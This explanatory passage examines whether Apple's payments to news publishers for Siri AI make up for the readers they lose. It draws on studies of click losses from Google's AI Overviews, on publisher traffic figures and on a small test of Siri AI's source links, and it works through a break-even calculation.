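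Many of these publishers have shown in other contracts that they are willing to sell to AI companies. Reuters and News Corp have agreements with Meta, The New York Times has one with Amazon, and the Financial Times is part of Google's News AI pilot. If any of them did refuse Apple, they may have objected to the price, the lack of a guaranteed minimum or the terms on training rights, rather than to appearing in an AI assistant.

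## Do the payments make up for lost readers?

When Siri AI answers the question about the Bank of England in two sentences, someone who would have opened a newspaper's report may no longer need to. The newspaper loses any advertising revenue from that visit and a small chance of gaining a subscriber. It breaks even if Apple's payment, plus the value of visits from users who tap source links, equals the value of the visits it lost.

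Lost visits are much harder to count than payments, because visits that don't happen leave no record. Most of the evidence on lost visits comes from Google's AI Overviews, which are older than Siri AI and reach far more people.

### How many clicks do AI answers remove?

The most convincing study is a randomized experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). Agarwal and Sen had 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer install an extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual.

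On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked through to websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen later revised this 38% drop to 39.8%. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) reports that a second randomized experiment also found a drop of about 40%.

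The loss across all searches is smaller, at roughly 15% of clicks, because only about 42% of the searches in the experiment triggered an AI Overview.

The loss of clicks may be smaller still for news. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got AI Overviews for 13.7% of them, with lower rates for politically sensitive topics. If each overview removed 38% of clicks, trending searches would lose about 5% of their clicks overall. But people ask assistants questions, and Google produced an overview for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions.

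Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is better known but less conclusive. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits.

Pew did not control who saw a summary, so the two groups of searches could differ in other ways. Somebody who searches for "Facebook" wants a website and probably gets no summary, while somebody who searches for a mountain's height gets a summary and may never have wanted a website. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Pew's data and found that the gap remained after they allowed for the length and wording of the query and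 for each person's habits, though they do not claim that the summaries caused it.

Google called Pew's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative. Google also argues that AI Overviews make searching easier, so people search more, and that the remaining clicks are higher quality. Digiday reports that Jason Kint, head of the American trade association Digital Content Next, dismissed the claim about "quality clicks" as vague.

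The experiment tested both arguments. People who saw AI Overviews did not search more often, and Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long they stayed on the websites they visited or how quickly they left. Two weeks may be too short for search habits to change, and all the participants used desktop computers. Even so, Google's objection that the searches in Pew's study were unusual applies less to this experiment, because it compared similar people doing their own everyday searches.

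### AI is not the only cause of falling traffic

Publishers' own figures also show declines. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned a study covering 10.8 billion page views at eight large publishing groups. Google Search referrals fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026). News publishers lost about 5%, and consumer and business titles lost 18%. Guides and how-to articles lost more than 20%, while opinion pieces gained 4%.

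Reeves projects that Google's referrals will halve by the third quarter of 2027 if they keep falling by 7.1% a quarter. The arithmetic is correct, since ten such falls would leave 48% of the referrals, but the projection assumes that one quarter's change will continue for two and a half years. The study also compares winter with spring. Referrals to travel articles rose by 22% and to sports articles by 37%, which may have more to do with the time of year than with AI.

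Digital Content Next compared its members' Google referrals over eight weeks in May and June 2025 with the same weeks a year earlier. The typical member's referrals fell by 10%, or 7% for news brands and 14% for others, according to Kint (2025), in *Google's push to AI hurts publisher traffic*. Only 19 companies supplied data. The analytics company Chartbeat, which has thousands of client websites, recorded a 34% fall in page views from Google Search between December 2024 and December 2025. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) adds that chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views, despite rapid growth.

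These figures include traffic lost for any reason. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives a better idea of how much AI Overviews contribute. It compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. After Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, average search visits to the English articles fell by 15.7%. Visits to the German ones fell by 10.8%, even though Google had not yet made AI Overviews standard in Germany. The study estimates the effect of AI Overviews as the difference, about 5%, and a comparison with French articles gave almost the same result.

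About two-thirds of the English decline therefore had other causes, such as seasonal changes in traffic or the spread of ChatGPT, which Germans could use too. The effect on American readers today is probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States and AI Overviews were rarer in 2024.

News sites have other problems. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits to publishers also fell after May 2024, and AI Overviews don't appear when someone types in a newspaper's address. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024. Business Insider, often cited as a victim of AI Overviews, lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but AI Overviews existed for only about the last third of that period.

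### Where did Siri AI's links lead?

Scire's test for Nieman Lab on 30 November is the only published evidence of how Siri AI links to news since Apple announced the deals. Scire asked for three things:

| Request | Main stories in the answer | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's news | The end of hurricane season; Amazon's re:Invent conference; the breakdown of talks on a unity government in Israel; a White House statement on Nvidia export controls; reports that Kim Jong Un will visit China | A USA Today Co. article on Yahoo News; a roundup from DailyAI |
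| The weekend's news | The seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to American data centres; a political shift to the right in Spain | An article on a South African news site about a United Nations conference; a press release about supply chains |
| News around Boston | Not specified | The homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |

Scire thought Siri AI answered "reasonably well", but none of the seven links led to a named partner's own website. In the answer about the weekend's news, neither of the two links related to the three main stories.

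The Boston links were relevant but imprecise. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) points out that a newspaper's front page can change completely within hours, so the reader has to work out which headline matches Siri's answer. The newspaper might not mind, because homepage visitors still see advertisements and may find something else to read, but some people will give up before they find the story.

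Three requests by one reporter are too few to show how often Siri AI links to its partners. Apple gave no starting dates, so some partners' work may not have been available yet. The Associated Press's work was available, but Siri AI may have used other sources for these answers. GeekRadar discussed the results the next day without running a new test, and nobody appears to have published a repeat since.

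### Why Siri AI may differ from Google

Siri AI could send publishers even fewer readers per question than Google does. Google's AI Overviews appear above a page of ordinary links, but an assistant's answer links only to its sources, and people who listen to a spoken answer are unlikely to tap them.

ChatGPT is probably a closer comparison. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison exaggerates the difference for news, because many ChatGPT sessions, such as requests for help with a birthday poem, have nothing to do with the web.

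On the other hand, publishers have less to lose from Siri. The older Siri was never a major source of visits to news sites, so a publisher loses a visit only when someone uses Siri AI instead of searching Google, opening a news app or going straight to the publisher's site. Questions that people would not otherwise have looked up don't reduce a publisher's traffic.

It is hard to predict how often Siri AI will replace a search. Shi and colleagues found that households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% roughly five to seven months after they started using ChatGPT. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, and their searching might have changed anyway. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts in February 2025, existing users without accounts showed no clear overall change in their other searches.

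Apple has not published how many news questions people ask Siri AI, or how often they tap a link.

### A break-even calculation

A simple example shows how large Apple's payment would need to be. Suppose Siri AI uses one newspaper's articles in 10 million answers a year, with these assumptions:

- For 10% of the answers, the user would otherwise have visited the newspaper, so it loses 1 million visits.
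- For 1% of the answers, the user taps the newspaper's link, which brings back 100,000 visits.
- Each visit earns the newspaper 2 cents from advertising.

The payment needed to break even is then:

(1,000,000 − 100,000) × $0.02 = $18,000 a year

That is less than a fifth of a cent per answer. The 2 cents assumes each visitor reads one page, and is near the middle of a range that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan derive from industry figures, $8.99 to $30.81 per 1,000 page views. The 1% is Pew's figure for AI summaries, and is too high for any single source because it covers all the sources in a summary.

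The 10% is a guess, but the experiment suggests it is reasonable. After counting taps, the newspaper loses nine visits for every 100 answers. In the experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks to all websites combined by about 23 for every 100 searches that showed one. If two or three publishers shared that loss, each would lose a similar number of visits to the newspaper.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

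| Change | Payment needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | $18,000 |
| Advertising earns $8.99 per 1,000 visits | About $8,100 |
| Advertising earns $30.81 per 1,000 visits | About $27,700 |
| Nobody taps the link | $20,000 |
| Users tap the link for 5% of answers | $10,000 |
| Half of the answers replace a visit | $98,000 |
| No answer replaces a visit | None; the newspaper gains $2,000 |
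| One visit in 1,000 leads to a subscription worth $100 | $108,000 |

Removing source links altogether costs this newspaper only $2,000, so Apple's promise to include them is worth little unless people tap them far more often than they tap the links in Google's summaries.

The two assumptions that matter most are how many answers replace a visit to a news site and how many visits lead to a subscription. A newspaper can estimate the subscription rate from its own records. Even Apple may not know how many visits its answers replace, but it could find out by switching off news answers for a random group of users and seeing whether they visited news sites more often.

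Only Apple knows how many answers use each publisher's work. That number doesn't affect whether the newspaper breaks even under a per-use rate, because the payment and the loss grow together. But if the payment comes from a fixed pool, the newspaper loses more visits as use grows and receives no more money.

These estimates assume that the $100 million pool, for which the reporting is weak, covers one year, that Apple pays out all of it, and that every publisher resembles this newspaper. The pool would then cover publishers' lost advertising revenue as long as Siri AI used their work no more than about 56 billion times a year. If one visit in 1,000 also led to a $100 subscription, the limit would fall to about 9 billion uses a year, or 25 million a day. If the $100 million also had to last five years, the limit would be 5 million a day.

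The 100 million uses a year in the earlier pool example are far below all these limits. Apple's pool could therefore be quite generous while few people ask Siri AI about the news, but inadequate if tens of millions start asking every morning.

Google's payments look much worse by the same test. Several small and midsize sites in its AI contribution pilot reportedly receive payments equal to at most about 0.1% of their advertising revenue. If such a site got only a fifth of its visits from Google Search and AI Overviews removed 5% of those, it would lose 1% of its visits, at least about ten times the loss the payment would cover.

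### Subscribers and regular readers

For a newspaper that depends on subscriptions, most of the value of a visit comes later. Somebody might read a few free articles in March, sign up for a newsletter in May and subscribe in September. If Siri AI had answered that person's questions in March, the newspaper would have lost a subscriber without knowing the person existed. Its advertising income would fall within weeks, but its subscription income might not fall for a year or more.

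Publishers could also lose existing subscribers. If Siri AI can use paywalled articles, some subscribers may decide its summaries are good enough and cancel. At $100 a year each, 1,000 cancellations would cost as much as all the lost new subscriptions in the example, but a count of lost visits would not include them. A publisher could reduce this risk by licensing only its routine news, if Apple allows that.

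Agarwal and Sen argue that licensing can replace some advertising income but not direct relationships with readers, and that it could leave publishers financially dependent on the company that pays them. A newspaper with a reader's email address can tell that reader about a new podcast or subscription offer. It can't do so with someone who only hears its reporting through Siri, because that person is Apple's customer. If Apple later cut the payments, the newspaper would have fewer regular readers to rely on for income.

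Siri AI could also bring publishers new readers. Somebody in Ohio who has never heard of The Globe and Mail might ask about a Canadian election, tap the link and come back the next week. A source link would then be worth more than the 2 cents in the example, but only if it led to the right article and the newspaper let the visitor read it.

The calculation does not fit every partner. Public broadcasters such as the BBC and RNZ depend much less on advertising, so their main loss is contact with the audience they exist to serve. When Siri AI uses an AP report to answer a question, a local newspaper that pays to publish AP's stories may lose the visit, while Apple's payment goes to AP.

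Turning Apple down doesn't necessarily bring readers back, because Siri AI can answer from another publisher's article. Publishers seem to see Google similarly. On 31 August 2026, Google opened its opt-out switch for AI search features to every website. Liu checked 14,871 websites that already blocked AI crawlers and so had the most obvious reason to leave. A week later, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them, and Liu found no sign that many left later, up to mid-November. Some owners may not have acted yet, but many probably expected to lose visits either way and preferred to keep the few that came through the links. A publisher that thinks the same about Siri AI has good reason to accept a payment well below its break-even point.
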